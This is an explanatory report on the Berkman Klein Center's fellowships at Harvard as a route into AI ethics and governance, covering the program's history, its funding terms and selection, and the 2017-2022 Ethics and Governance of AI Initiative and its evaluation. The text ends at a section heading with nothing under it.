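# Harvard's Berkman Klein Center fellowships as a way into AI ethics and governance

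## The Center and what a fellow does there

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard University studies digital technology and the rules that ought to govern it. Each year it takes in scholars and working professionals as fellows, who do independent or joint research for a fixed term, usually a year or less. The Center grew out of a law school's interest in the early internet, but most of its new fellows work on artificial intelligence (AI). That makes the fellowship a possible way into AI ethics and governance for people who did not train as engineers.

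AI ethics concerns what people who build and use AI systems owe to everyone those systems affect: fair treatment, protection from harm, an explanation, and sometimes a way to refuse. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. In practice the two overlap. For example, one person might test a hiring program for discrimination while another drafts the rule that requires the test.

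The fellows who arrived in 2026 give an idea of who employs people to do this kind of work. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Announces New Fellows for Spring 2026* (2026) includes Aaron Alva, an attorney and technologist who had advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, and Isabel Hahn, who works on AI policy at the European Union's delegation to the United States. Rebecca MacKinnon had led policy advocacy for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Catherine Feldman had run product teams at Microsoft and then founded a council that develops standards for responsible AI. The Center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026), which lists the autumn arrivals, adds several universities and a think tank, the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, where Danielle Canty directs technology policy programs. All of these people were already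 doing this kind of work before they became fellows.

There is some disagreement about how much engineering the work requires. Alex Pascal, the Center's executive director, argued in *Harvard Expert*, a 2026 Harvard Magazine interview, that policymakers do not need a deep technical understanding of AI to regulate it. He sees their core job as setting incentives, safeguards and ways to hold developers accountable. Other parts of the field are technical, and some of the Center's fellows write software to monitor or contain AI systems.

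### From a seminar to a thirtieth anniversary

The Center's tenth-anniversary timeline traces its origins to a 1994 seminar on law, technology and society that the Harvard law professors Charles Nesson and Arthur Miller taught to a handful of students, including Jonathan Zittrain. Nesson and Zittrain founded the Center on Law and Technology at Harvard Law School in 1996. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they meant to study how cyberspace worked and the "need or lack thereof for laws and sanctions". The Berkman family gave $5.4 million in 1997, and the Center became the Berkman Center in 1998. In 1999 it began the teaching program that became its Cyberlaw Clinic.

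This background partly explains why an internet center at a law school came to host work on AI. Its founders had asked what norms a new technology was producing and whether existing law could cope, and the same questions apply to AI almost unchanged. The Center had also grown beyond the law school, becoming a university-wide center in 2008 that reports to both Harvard's provost and the dean of the law school. It took its present name in 2016 after a gift from Michael Klein, a law school graduate, and in 2017 it launched the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative with the MIT Media Lab.

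The Center then focused much of its attention on social media for several years. In 2023, an eight-figure donation funded its Applied Social Media Lab, according to the student newspaper report *Berkman Klein Center Announces Applied Social Media Lab, Funded Through Eight-Figure Donation* (Shah, 2023). AI became the Center's main research agenda in 2025, when it hired Josh Joseph as its first Chief AI Scientist.

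Zittrain is now faculty director. Harvard Law School's *Jonathan L. Zittrain* lists his professorships in law, public policy and computer science. Pascal took over as executive director in July 2025. He had served on the National Security Council staff under President Obama and, from 2021 to 2023, as a special assistant to the president who helped lead US policy on AI (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Katy Doyle, who had spent twelve years at Harvard's Center for International Development, became managing director in 2026. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meet BKC's New Managing Director* (2026) lists preparing for Berkman Klein's thirtieth anniversary among her tasks.

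Fellows were part of the Center's design from the start. In *Fifteen Lessons from the Berkman Fellows Program* (2015), a Berkman Center study by David Weinberger, Zittrain explained that the founders wanted to work with people who did not fit a traditional university appointment, and a fellowship allowed it. The first fellow was John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming cattle rancher, internet activist and lyricist for the Grateful Dead.

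### Four kinds of "Berkman people"

A mention of the Berkman Klein Center on a CV can mean any of four things. A fellow in the ordinary sense was selected through the open call, a public round of applications that the Center normally holds once a year. The Center tells applicants that these fellows are not Harvard employees.

Project fellows work on projects the Center has already chosen. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fellowship Program* describes separate calls for these fellows at any point in the year, only some of them for paid employee posts. As of 2015, the Center had eight to ten employee fellows a year, working on projects such as student privacy and internet governance.

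Faculty associates and affiliates have looser ties to the Center than fellows do. A faculty associate holds a teaching post at another university. An affiliate may be a former fellow or anyone else the Center wants to stay in touch with. Nobody can apply for either role. Senior staff and faculty directors invite people, sometimes including those who applied for a fellowship.

These looser ties are common. Of the eight people in the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Welcomes 2025-26 New Community Members* (2025), five were affiliates, two were faculty associates and one was a fellow. The fellow, Sean McGregor, studies what it would take to insure AI systems. Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University who applies language models to legal problems, joined as a faculty associate. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, joined as an affiliate. People also move between categories.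 Sahana Udupa and Upol Ehsan were fellows in 2024–25 and faculty associates the year after. The title "affiliate" is therefore no evidence that someone spent a year in Cambridge or won a competitive place.

### A fellowship year

Nearly everything public about the content of the year comes from the Center, and the terms change from one call to the next. For 2026–27 the Berkman Klein Center asked each applicant for a research proposal of two to three pages, tied if possible to one of five priorities:

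- AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over time with little supervision
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a language model
- tests for qualities of AI systems other than intelligence, such as loyalty or social understanding
- the effect of AI on relationships, creativity, faith and other parts of human life
- dialogue between people who want faster AI development, people who fear catastrophe from it and people who think it overhyped

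A lawyer could plausibly write a proposal on liability for AI agents, and a historian or theologian would find most room under human life.

Fellows set their own agenda in their proposals. This was less true under the Berkman Klein Center's *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2025-2026*, when fellows were to join one of six "workstreams", each under a faculty member, and settle their projects as a group in the autumn. A proposal could include individual articles or manuscripts, but not as its centerpiece. The next call returned to independent research.

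A full appointment runs from September to the end of August. The spring 2026 group had a shorter one, from 9 March to 31 August. The academic year opens with a gathering, which in 2025 drew nearly 100 new and returning community members, by the Berkman Klein Center's count. Fellows get a place in shared offices on the law school campus. In older guidance, the Center asked them to be there at least three days a week, including Tuesdays. For 2026–27, it encourages fellows to live in Cambridge for most of the appointment, and it considers remote fellowships case by case.

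Fellows have long met weekly. The Berkman Klein Center's *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2024-2025* gives the fullest description, in which fellows design and run weekly sessions to present research to one another, and also hold working groups, training sessions and shared meals. Much of this depends on the fellows' initiative. In 2015 their groups included a privacy law reading group, a circle for people writing books, and one that met to write in silence.

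Fellows can use Harvard's libraries and sit in on courses across the university if the professor agrees. Some arrange to teach, though the Center does not promise this. Fellows can generally expect contact with students, because the Center looks for fellows who want to mentor them and recruits student researchers at events such as its *2026 Student Open House*. Contact with faculty varies. Some fellows have to seek professors out, while Sam Suri, a security researcher in the 2026–27 group, will work directly with the computer scientist James Mickens, a member of the Center's board, on ways to confine AI models that misbehave.

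By the end of the fellowship, each fellow must have produced "at least one significant public output". This can be a research paper, policy brief, software, dataset, podcast, op-ed or blog post, or a workshop that leads to something public. The Center's examples from past fellows include a multi-day conference for trust and safety workers, who police abuse on online platforms, and a closed workshop where regulators, platform representatives and content creators drew up recommendations for federal policy and industry standards. More recently, the Center scheduled a public workshop for 18 November 2026 on whether people's relationships with AI are healthy, based on research by the fellow Amelia Miller. A fellow could meet the requirement with a book chapter or a blog post, so completing a fellowship is little evidence of how much someone produced.

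### What the 2015 study found

The Center's guidance to applicants includes only one extended study of the program, by Weinberger. The Ford Foundation, a long-standing funder of the Center, paid for the study to draw lessons for other institutions. Weinberger treated it as journalism, interviewing "a cross-section of fellows, faculty, and staff" and holding a group session at one of the fellows' weekly meetings.

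His main explanation was that the Center chose a community rather than a set of individuals. Hundreds of people applied, and far more were qualified than the Center could take, so staff telephoned promising candidates partly to find out who worked well with others. They also tried to choose fellows from different disciplines and with different goals. Two people interested in privacy, one hoping to become a professor and the other to start a software company, could help each other because they were not competing for the same thing. About half of each year's fellows stayed on from the year before and passed on the Center's habits.

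Weinberger also stressed physical presence. The Center had come to require residence because collaboration often began when two people happened to sit at the same table. Beyond that, it required only a lunchtime talk on Tuesdays and a two-hour fellows' meeting in the afternoon, with no fixed output for those working on their own projects. He also credited the long-running research projects around the fellows, a culture of building software and organizations as well as writing papers, a stable staff, and Harvard's ability to attract speakers and partners.

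The study reports some problems. The Center paid only a few fellows, which kept less privileged people away. Some fellows saw less of the faculty than they had hoped. Staff numbers had not kept pace with the program, which grew from 34 fellows in 2007–08 to 61 in 2013–14, then fell to 47 in 2015–16. Kit Walsh, a former fellow, recalled a period when colleagues were too polite to criticize a speaker's work in the meeting and saved their objections for dinner.

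It is nonetheless an insider's study. Weinberger had been a fellow from 2004 to 2009, and when he wrote it he was a senior researcher at the Center and a member of its Fellows Advisory Board. Staff, fellows and faculty collaborated on the text. He set out to learn what made the program successful, so he assumed from the start that it was. He did not say how many people he interviewed or how he chose them. He did not compare the fellows with rejected applicants or the program with other fellowships, and he did not systematically record what fellows did next. The former fellows whose later careers he mentions are mostly prominent ones. The study is good evidence of how the Center worked and what its members valued, but it cannot show that the fellowship changed anyone's career. The Center has since warned applicants that parts of the study are out of date.

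### How such a year might help someone change fields

The Center has career changers in mind. Its 2024–25 call describes fellows who may be starting, questioning or "pivoting from" established careers. The year could help them in several ways, though all of these are hypotheses.

The most obvious benefit of a fellowship is time. The Center expects fellows to be free of most of their regular commitments. In eight or twelve months, a lawyer or historian could learn the basics of a new subject and find out whether they like it before permanently leaving their old career. This only works for someone who can afford to take the year.

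Harvard's name may also help fellows, since an employer who cannot judge a newcomer's grasp of AI policy may rely on the Center's decision to select them. Hasit Shah, a former fellow, told Weinberger that the association "opens doors". Willow Brugh, who was already well established in her own work, said she discovered what institutional credibility felt like when she became an affiliate. Affiliate is a looser title than fellow, so some of the benefit may come from the name and have little to do with what happens during the year.

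Contacts could matter more than either. A newcomer in the spring 2026 group would have met a former adviser to a federal regulator, an EU policy official and a retired senior engineer from Microsoft and Google, any of whom might hear of a job before it was advertised. Fellows can also keep in touch after the appointment ends, through mailing lists and, since 2025, BKCircle, a forum for current and former members.

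The work fellows must produce might give a career changer something on AI to show an employer. Sara Watson, a fellow in 2013–14, described an op-ed writing session led by the security expert Bruce Schneier, after which several colleagues published pieces. Applicants already have to submit samples of their work, though, so the gain would be largest for people whose earlier writing was on other subjects.

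Finally, fellows get practice talking to engineers. At a 2025 workshop held by the Center, technologists and other researchers and practitioners discussed TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays what a chatbot is inferring about its user, such as age or gender, and how those guesses alter its answers. To discuss whether the public should have such a tool, a lawyer has to understand roughly what it measures, and an engineer has to understand why a wrong guess about someone's gender might matter in law. Regular conversations like this could well teach a skill that employers want. But the Center also looks for fluency between technical and non-technical people when it selects fellows, so those who have this skill at the end of the year may have arrived with it.

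## Who is admitted and who pays

The Berkman Klein Center published its terms for 2026–27 in a call that closed on 5 December 2025. Applicants could ask to come from January to August 2026, for the following academic year, or for whichever period the Center preferred. The Center had no annual call open in April 2026, though one for 2027–28 may have opened since. The timing is hard to predict because deadlines usually fell in January until 2024, but the next two were in April and December 2025.

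### How the Center chooses

An application consists of a CV, a cover letter of one or two pages, the research proposal, up to three work samples and the names of two references. The work samples should ideally relate to the proposal or show that the applicant could carry it out. The Berkman Klein Center may request recommendation letters for finalists or telephone their references. In 2019 it required two letters from every applicant.

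Applicants also fill in a form about their discipline, their sector, how much money they want and whether they would have to decline without it. The Berkman Klein Center also asks there whether they know anyone in its community, possibly to spot conflicts of interest. But in its FAQ, the Center tells applicants that many people have found it helpful to talk to its members, mainly to see where they might fit in, which is easier for someone who already knows people in the field.

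Senior staff and faculty directors review the applications, often consult other community members who know the subject, and may interview finalists. The board of directors then makes the final decision. This is fairly recent, since the faculty directors made the decision under the Berkman Klein Center's *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2020-2021*.

Reviewers judge applicants by the standards of each applicant's occupation, so a practitioner with a new idea does not need a professor's list of publications. They also look for qualities such as curiosity and kindness. Because they consider the make-up of the whole class, they could turn down a good applicant if someone similar had also applied.

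The FAQ is out of date on two points. In it, the Center rules out fully remote fellowships and says it does not typically take people for only three or four months. The latest call is open to remote fellows and to appointments of up to eight months, and the form has an option for people who would live elsewhere and not visit Cambridge at all. However, fellows whose visas the Center sponsors must live in the area throughout their fellowship.

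### What the Center has paid

Most fellows admitted through the open call used to receive no money from the Center. The Berkman Klein Center's *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2019-2020* states that stipends were rare and that applicants would have to support themselves through a grant, a sabbatical, consulting work or the job they already had. The Center reserved its few stipends for people from underrepresented groups who had financial need. The Center's *Stipends For Candidates in the 2019-2020 Open Call for Fellows* puts past awards at $5,000 to $36,000, with a median of $12,000, and describes the money as a supplement to other funding.

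By 2022–23 the Center was paying a few people much more. The Berkman Klein Center's *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2022-2023* offered three fellowships with a stipend of $72,000, plus $5,000 for expenses. The second half of the stipend depended on a mid-year review. The Center expected to take at least three more people who had their own funding and to give each of them $10,000. All fellows were to treat the fellowship as a full-time job. The *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2023-2024* raised the full stipend to $75,000, again for three people.

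The maximum has stayed at $75,000 since then, so inflation has reduced its value. But the Berkman Klein Center has changed how it divides the money. In 2024–25 it paid PhD students $5,000, while other applicants could request up to $10,000 in partial support or up to $75,000 for their full costs. It expected to offer "very few fellowships with stipends of $50,000 or greater". For 2026–27 a fully funded fellow can receive up to $6,250 a month, and the Center no longer promises anything extra to people with outside funding.

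| Year | Money from the Center | Outside work | Residence in Cambridge | PhD students | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | A small number of stipends; requests up to $48,000 | Allowed | Required in most cases | Eligible | Eight broad areas, one on AI |
| 2022–23 | Three stipends of $72,000, plus $5,000 for expenses; $10,000 for the externally funded | Free of most other commitments | September to May | Not eligible | Three examples, one on AI |
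| 2024–25 | $5,000 for PhD students; up to $10,000 partial or $75,000 full; up to $5,000 in research costs for the externally funded | Free of most other commitments, except PhD studies | September to May | Eligible | 17 examples, two on AI |
| 2025–26 | Up to $75,000; $10,000 for the externally funded | Free of most other commitments | September to May | No track for them | Six workstreams, four on AI |
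| 2026–27 | Up to $6,250 a month; no stipend for the externally funded | Free of most other commitments | Strongly encouraged | Not mentioned | Five priorities, all on AI |

The Center has not always applied these terms strictly. For 2026–27 it invited professors and people who had recently finished a doctorate, but it described two of the fellows it announced in August 2026 as PhD candidates. They may have been about to graduate, or the Center may have made exceptions. When it announced Isabel Hahn's fellowship in March 2026, it also described her as based in San Francisco and still in her European Union post. Since 2022 the Center has acknowledged that fellows who bring their own funding may have other commitments, so an applicant who cannot leave a job completely still has reason to ask.

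### What a year would cost a lawyer

Suppose a lawyer earning $150,000 takes a year of unpaid leave and moves to Cambridge. The Center's calls do not estimate living costs, but a rough budget is $75,000, the most the Center would pay towards a fellow's full costs in 2024–25. That cap does not measure local prices, and a family could need considerably more.

A full stipend would cover this budget before tax, but the lawyer would still give up $75,000 in pay. With a partial stipend of $25,000, the lawyer would have to find another $50,000 from savings, a partner's income or a grant. With no stipend, the lawyer would have to find the full $75,000 and would lose the entire $150,000 salary. A shorter stay would reduce both the costs and the stipend. If the Center paid the spring 2026 fellows at the maximum monthly rate, each appointment was worth about $36,000.

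In earlier calls the Center warned that fellows would get no severance pay or layoff benefits when the fellowship ended. Fellows may have to report the stipend to the tax authorities themselves. They also need health insurance. Until 2024–25 they could not buy it through Harvard, and since then the Center has told them to check whether they are eligible.

These terms favor professors on paid sabbatical, who can keep their salary and return to a secure job. They also suit people with savings, a well-paid partner or a home in the Boston area. A full stipend might be a raise for a poorly paid humanities lecturer, but it is among the most competitive awards.

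Asking for money may also affect the chance of admission. In 2019–20 the Center promised that requesting a stipend would not influence its review, although it might offer a fellowship without a stipend. According to the FAQ, it now compares applicants who want its funding with one another and reviews those with only outside funding separately. It does not publish how many people apply in each group, so it is unclear which group has better odds.

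The move to full-time fellowships had mixed effects for people changing careers. Under the 2019–20 terms, a local lawyer could have tried out a new field by spending Tuesdays at the Center while keeping a job. The newer terms give a few people enough money to stop working for a year, but make the fellowship harder for anyone who needs a salary and does not get a stipend.

### From internet questions to AI

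Until recently, AI was a small part of what the Center asked applicants to study. In 2019–20, the ethics and governance of AI was one of eight topics, alongside subjects such as libraries and privacy. For 2022–23, the Center suggested three topics: how governments and companies could put AI principles into practice, copyright in teaching, and fairer access to learning. Only two of the 17 topics listed for 2024–25 were about AI; the others included digital identity, quantum computing and the metaverse. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) nonetheless called AI one of three pillars of its public programming that year, along with social media and university discourse.

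For 2025–26, the Berkman Klein Center replaced its open list with six workstreams. Four covered AI: the ethics of interpretability, AI ethics more broadly, the risks of AI agents, and policy for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The other two covered social media safety and debate at universities. The next call had five priorities, all concerning AI.

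The Center was building its own technical research at the same time. Josh Joseph, its first Chief AI Scientist, has a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT, had helped lead an MIT project on understanding and engineering intelligence, and had taught a course on AI agents and the law with Jonathan Zittrain. When he arrived in 2025, the Center asked him to find ways to measure and guide the agency of AI systems and to develop tests for qualities other than intelligence. Both subjects became priorities for the 2026–27 fellows. In 2025 the Center also closed its Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which had brought together nearly 40 scholars and practitioners over three years. People who study the internet but not AI now have fewer ways to join the Center as a result.

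The 2026–27 call sets out detailed qualifications for technical applicants, which the Center strongly encourages but does not require. Those who propose scientific research should have:

- a doctorate in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience
- skill in Python and in the main software libraries for building AI models
- papers as primary author at peer-reviewed computer science conferences, or comparable technical work
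- the ability to explain their work to people without technical training

Applicants who want to build research software should meet at least three of six criteria. These include an advanced technical degree or equivalent experience, familiarity with tools for building AI agents, and practice running models that anyone can download. A lawyer or historian who has taken a few programming courses would probably not compete well in either group.

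Applicants can mark their project as non-technical, and the Center lists no particular degree or software skills for those who do. It expects them to have already done the kind of work they propose and to have contributed to public or scholarly debate. A lawyer who has published on product liability might therefore qualify without earlier work on AI. The 2025–26 terms were harder for newcomers to meet, because even practitioners needed earlier publications related to AI or to social media and online communication. The Center says it particularly welcomes people who combine technical and non-technical expertise, so a non-technical applicant may still be at some disadvantage.

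The Center also advertised one place in 2025–26 for scholars of law, public policy, philosophy, political theory and similar subjects. *BKC-Allen Lab Fellowship* describes a year split between the Center and the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at Harvard Kennedy School, with a stipend of $75,000. One aim was to make technologists at the Center confront the ethics and politics of what they were building. Candidates had to have already done research on the ethics and governance of new technologies, and the fellow could not hold another job. The Center did not mention a fellow shared with the Allen Lab when it announced its new members in September 2025 or March 2026.

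Announcing the August 2026 group, Alex Pascal described AI and the human experience as an emerging focus for the Center. This may not mean more places for humanists, since several of the group are computer scientists, including Sabriya Alam, who will study how Muslims in the United States use AI for religious guidance.

### The 2025 funding warning and the size of recent groups

In the 2025–26 call, the Center warned that financial uncertainty might affect the size of the cohort "or the ability to host one at all". Harvard had paused staff and faculty hiring in March 2025 because of changes in federal policy. In *Financial Stewardship*, the letter announcing the pause, Harvard also told schools to scrutinize discretionary spending and new multiyear commitments. It allowed exceptions to the pause, such as posts essential to projects funded by gifts or grants. The Center told applicants that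 Harvard's statement applied to fellowships, even though most fellows are not employees. By July, Harvard had extended the freeze and was preparing to lose up to $1 billion a year in revenue, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025).

The Berkman Klein Center named only one new fellow in September 2025, Sean McGregor. In March 2026, it announced that Hayley Song and Jim Cowie had also started in the fall, bringing that season's total to at least three. Another 14 fellows joined in March. The Center then named 15 new fellows for fall 2026, including one in a joint journalism fellowship with Harvard's Nieman Foundation.

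The small autumn group is consistent with the funding warning, but the Center did not explain the group's size. The change of executive director and research agenda that summer could also have delayed appointments. Rebecca Tabasky, the Center's director of community, attributed the unusual March start to the urgency of developments in AI and did not mention money. The Center did not repeat the funding warning in its call for 2026–27.

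These figures do not show how hard it is to get in, and the Center's FAQ gives no applicant numbers. By contrast, New America (2023), a Washington think tank, reported nearly 300 applications for the 15 places in its 2024 class of National Fellows.

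## The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative with the MIT Media Lab

From 2017 to 2022, the Center and the MIT Media Lab ran the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which conducted research and gave about $23 million to universities, nonprofits, newsrooms and small companies. Unlike the open-call fellowship, it reached people mainly through courses, jobs on funded projects, and Assembly, a program of about fourteen weeks for working professionals.

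### Who paid and who chose

The funders announced the Initiative on 10 January 2017 with $27 million. According to Omidyar Network (2017), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, an investment firm for social causes founded by Pierre Omidyar of eBay, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, a US charity that supports journalism and civic life, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. A later evaluation gives the total as $26 million and does not list Pallotta as a funder, which would account for the difference.

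The initiative's stated aim was to "apply the humanities, the social sciences and other disciplines" to AI. The funders wanted philosophers, faith leaders, lawyers and economists to help shape the technology alongside engineers. Urs Gasser, then the Center's executive director, told The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* in February 2017 that the Center was focused more on algorithms already affecting people than on the longer-term risks of human-like AI.

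The Miami Foundation, which manages charitable funds for other donors, was the fiscal sponsor. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight principals, including Hoffman, Omidyar, Gasser, Jonathan Zittrain and Joichi Ito, the director of the Media Lab. In October 2017 the Initiative set up an 18-member steering committee, with six voting members, to advise on grants. The committee hired Tim Hwang as director. He had a law degree from Berkeley and had been Google's global public policy lead on AI. He later became a research fellow at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University.

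Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative for the consultancy Caribou Digital, write that its selection process was meant to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formality. Annual grants to the two anchor institutions totaled $14.5 million, or 62% of the money, with $8.3 million going to the Center and $6.2 million to the Media Lab. Another $8.1 million went in 29 grants to organizations that Hwang or the anchor institutions found through their own contacts. The only open call came in 2019, when the Initiative gave $750,000 to seven projects on AI and the news. An organization without connections to Harvard, MIT or Hwang could therefore compete for about 3% of the total.

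The evaluators list five more grants to other parts of Harvard, totaling about $1.3 million, so Harvard and MIT together received roughly two-thirds of the money.

### The first grants

The Initiative made its first grants in July 2017. According to Omidyar Network (2017), they totaled $7.6 million, with $5.9 million going to the two anchor institutions and $1.7 million to seven other organizations. Some of the seven received more later. Work was to start in three areas: media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles.

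| Recipient | Location | First project | Total from the Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | New York | Research on bias, data collection and health care as AI enters existing infrastructure | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio | Rio de Janeiro | Projects on AI in Latin America and a symposium on AI and inclusion | $280,000 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, UK | Legal and technical work on interpretability | $252,000 |
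| Access Now | Brussels | Guidelines on the European Union's new data protection law | $200,000 |
| Data & Society | New York | Ethnographic studies of the human labor behind AI systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML | International | A research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | $167,000 |
| Digital Asia Hub | Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

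Several of these projects needed legal or social science skills more than engineering skills. Data & Society, for example, used ethnography, the close observation of people at work, to find out what humans were doing inside systems that looked automatic. The list also shows that existing ties mattered, since the Center had incubated Digital Asia Hub.

### Research and teaching

At the launch, the funders promised a joint class of AI Fellows for the two anchor institutions. The evaluators' list of what the Center did with its grants includes fellowships through Assembly and a program called Techtopia, but not the joint class or the open-call fellowship. Individual fellows could still contribute to the Initiative. In 2018, for example, the fellow Aida Joaquin Acosta wrote introductions to autonomous vehicles for policymakers with the Center's researchers. The evaluators count these among the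 Initiative's publications, though that does not establish who paid for Acosta's time.

Lawyers had the clearest role. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020) describes Algorithms and Justice, a project led by the Cyberlaw Clinic on how governments use automated tools. Project members wrote to the Massachusetts legislature about risk assessments, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear for trial. The Center also ran a forum on privacy, cybersecurity and AI for state attorneys general and their staff, which drew people from 36 offices over four meetings.

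metaLAB, a Harvard group that makes art and experimental media, was the main outlet for the humanities. It produced ten projects on AI and showed them in more than 45 exhibitions. The anchor institutions also taught three university courses, one on the ethics and governance of AI, one on AI and the law, and one on compliance and computation. The evaluators found that none still appeared to be running in 2022.

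The Initiative's grants to other organizations also created some jobs and fellowships. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union used part of its $500,000 grant to hire a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, who worked on a campaign against police use of face recognition. Mozilla, the City University of New York and two other Harvard centers ran fellowships with money from the Initiative. So a person could have entered the field through the Initiative without any tie to the Berkman Klein Center.

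### Assembly and the Data Nutrition Project

Assembly brought together people from companies, government, universities and nonprofits to build projects in small teams. The first cohort, in 2017, worked on digital security and took a three-week course at Harvard before twelve weeks of project work. The next two cohorts worked on AI. By 2019 the opening stage had shrunk to two weeks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2019 Assembly Cohort* (2019).

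The 17 participants that year were well into their careers. At least eight had technical or product jobs, at employers such as Google and Indeed. The others included a communication professor, a deputy editor at Harvard Business Review and an operations officer from Naval Special Warfare Command. Assembly was not an entry-level program, though it could introduce such people to AI ethics or to one another.

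The Assembly fellowship's subject changed to disinformation in 2020 (Berkman Klein Center, *Announcing the 2020 Assembly Fellowship Cohort*, 2020). In 2021 the Center brought back five earlier teams, twenty fellows in all, to continue their projects on disinformation, cybersecurity and ethical AI (Berkman Klein Center, *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort*, 2021).

The Initiative clearly supported the two AI years. Its funders promised to back the 2018 theme, and the Center described the 2019 cohort as part of the Initiative. It is less clear who paid for the last two cohorts, because the Center's annual grants covered only 2017 to 2019. The Initiative separately gave $60,000 to help Assembly teams develop their projects.

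The Data Nutrition Project is the best example of what Assembly could produce. It began in the 2018 cohort, whose members included Kasia Chmielinski, then a technologist at the US Digital Service, a federal unit that improves government technology. The team designed a label for datasets, modeled on the nutrition label on packaged food. Someone about to train an AI system could read it to learn what the data contained and where it might mislead.

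If software for recognizing skin cancer is trained mostly on images of light skin, it may do worse on dark skin, and a hospital using it may not notice until patients have suffered. The project looked into this problem with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. Chmielinski told the evaluators that none of the major dermatology datasets they had assessed was representative in skin color.

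The Initiative later gave the project $230,000, and the project was one of the five that returned to Assembly in 2021. A part-time team was still running it in 2022. Assembly had helped start a lasting organization, but the organization also needed further grants, and at least Chmielinski already had technical experience before joining Assembly.

Some evidence suggests that Assembly changed participants' careers. One member of the 2019 cohort became a full-time ethicist at the company where they already worked. Another, Ania Calderon, became managing director of Data & Society and said that working in an interdisciplinary team had led to the move. But Calderon was already executive director of the Open Data Charter when she joined Assembly, so she was moving from one senior policy job to another. The evaluators add that some people who wrote funded research went on to governments, Google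 or Facebook, but do not say how many.

### "Principled Artificial Intelligence"

The evaluators also list the Center's study of AI principles among the research its grants supported. In 2018, companies, governments and campaign groups were publishing statements of principle so quickly that Jessica Fjeld, the study's lead author, had been collecting them in browser tabs and printouts. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalled wanting a way to measure how similar the statements were.

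*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent documents on AI principles and sorted 47 principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. It concluded that a consensus was forming around these themes, but that the documents often interpreted the same principle differently.

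People trained in law could do this work because it depended on close reading and classification. The study's record on SSRN, a site for sharing research papers, lists three of the five authors as law students, two at Harvard and one at Exeter, and lists Fjeld and Adam Nagy at the Center. These affiliations date from the 2020 paper and may no longer be current. The study compared what organizations wrote, so it could not show whether any of them kept to it, a limit that matters for the dispute over ethics washing.

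### What the 2022 evaluation found

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital to evaluate the Initiative in August 2021, when the Initiative's money was running out, and the Knight Foundation published the evaluation a year later. The evaluators read more than 200 documents, mostly proposals, agreements and grantees' reports. They asked 37 people for interviews and spoke to 30, of whom 25 were grantees, three were from the anchor institutions and two were from outside organizations. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees and received eight replies.

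Nearly all of this evidence came from grant recipients, and the evaluators did not compare them with similar organizations that had received no grants. The Initiative had never set out how its grants were supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its reasoning before they could judge the results.

They counted more than 250 publications and 21 software products. In a random sample of 45 academic works, about a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which had received 6% of the money, reported nothing beyond their own papers or prototypes.

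The claims of influence vary in strength. Amazon publicly credited research from the Oxford Internet Institute, another grantee, for bias tests it added to its software, so that claim does not rest on the grantee's word alone. The evaluators report that the Massachusetts legislature changed its bill in line with the letter, but they rely on reports by the Center and the Media Lab and an interview with Ito, who had signed it. The Berkman Klein Center also says it gave expert guidance to the group behind the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Forty-two countries adopted the principles, but many other advisers presumably contributed, and the evaluators call the Center's link to them tentative.

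The anchor institutions had promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics. Interviewees disagreed about whether such a community existed and how much Harvard and MIT had done to create it. To support the view that the two were leaders, the evaluators cited a ranking that put Harvard first and MIT third for published AI research, but it covers AI in general and is weak evidence of leadership in ethics or governance. The evaluators also found no official effort to bring the funded projects together and no sustained collaboration between the Center and the Media Lab.

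The evaluators' other main criticism was that the money went to too narrow a set of institutions. Universities received 80% of it, and only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States. The evaluators quoted Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, who said that many AI fellowships went to people already in the field and financially secure. He was describing AI fellowships generally, but the remark would fit Assembly's 2019 cohort fairly well.

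The Initiative ended in 2022 without a successor, but several projects it had funded survived. The FAT ML workshop had grown into a large annual conference, now called FAccT. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, used $750,000 from the Initiative to get started and raised $25 million. DigiChina, which translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy, moved from New America to Stanford with new funding. The Center folded Assembly into its Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which has since closed.

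### Ito's resignation and the charge of ethics washing

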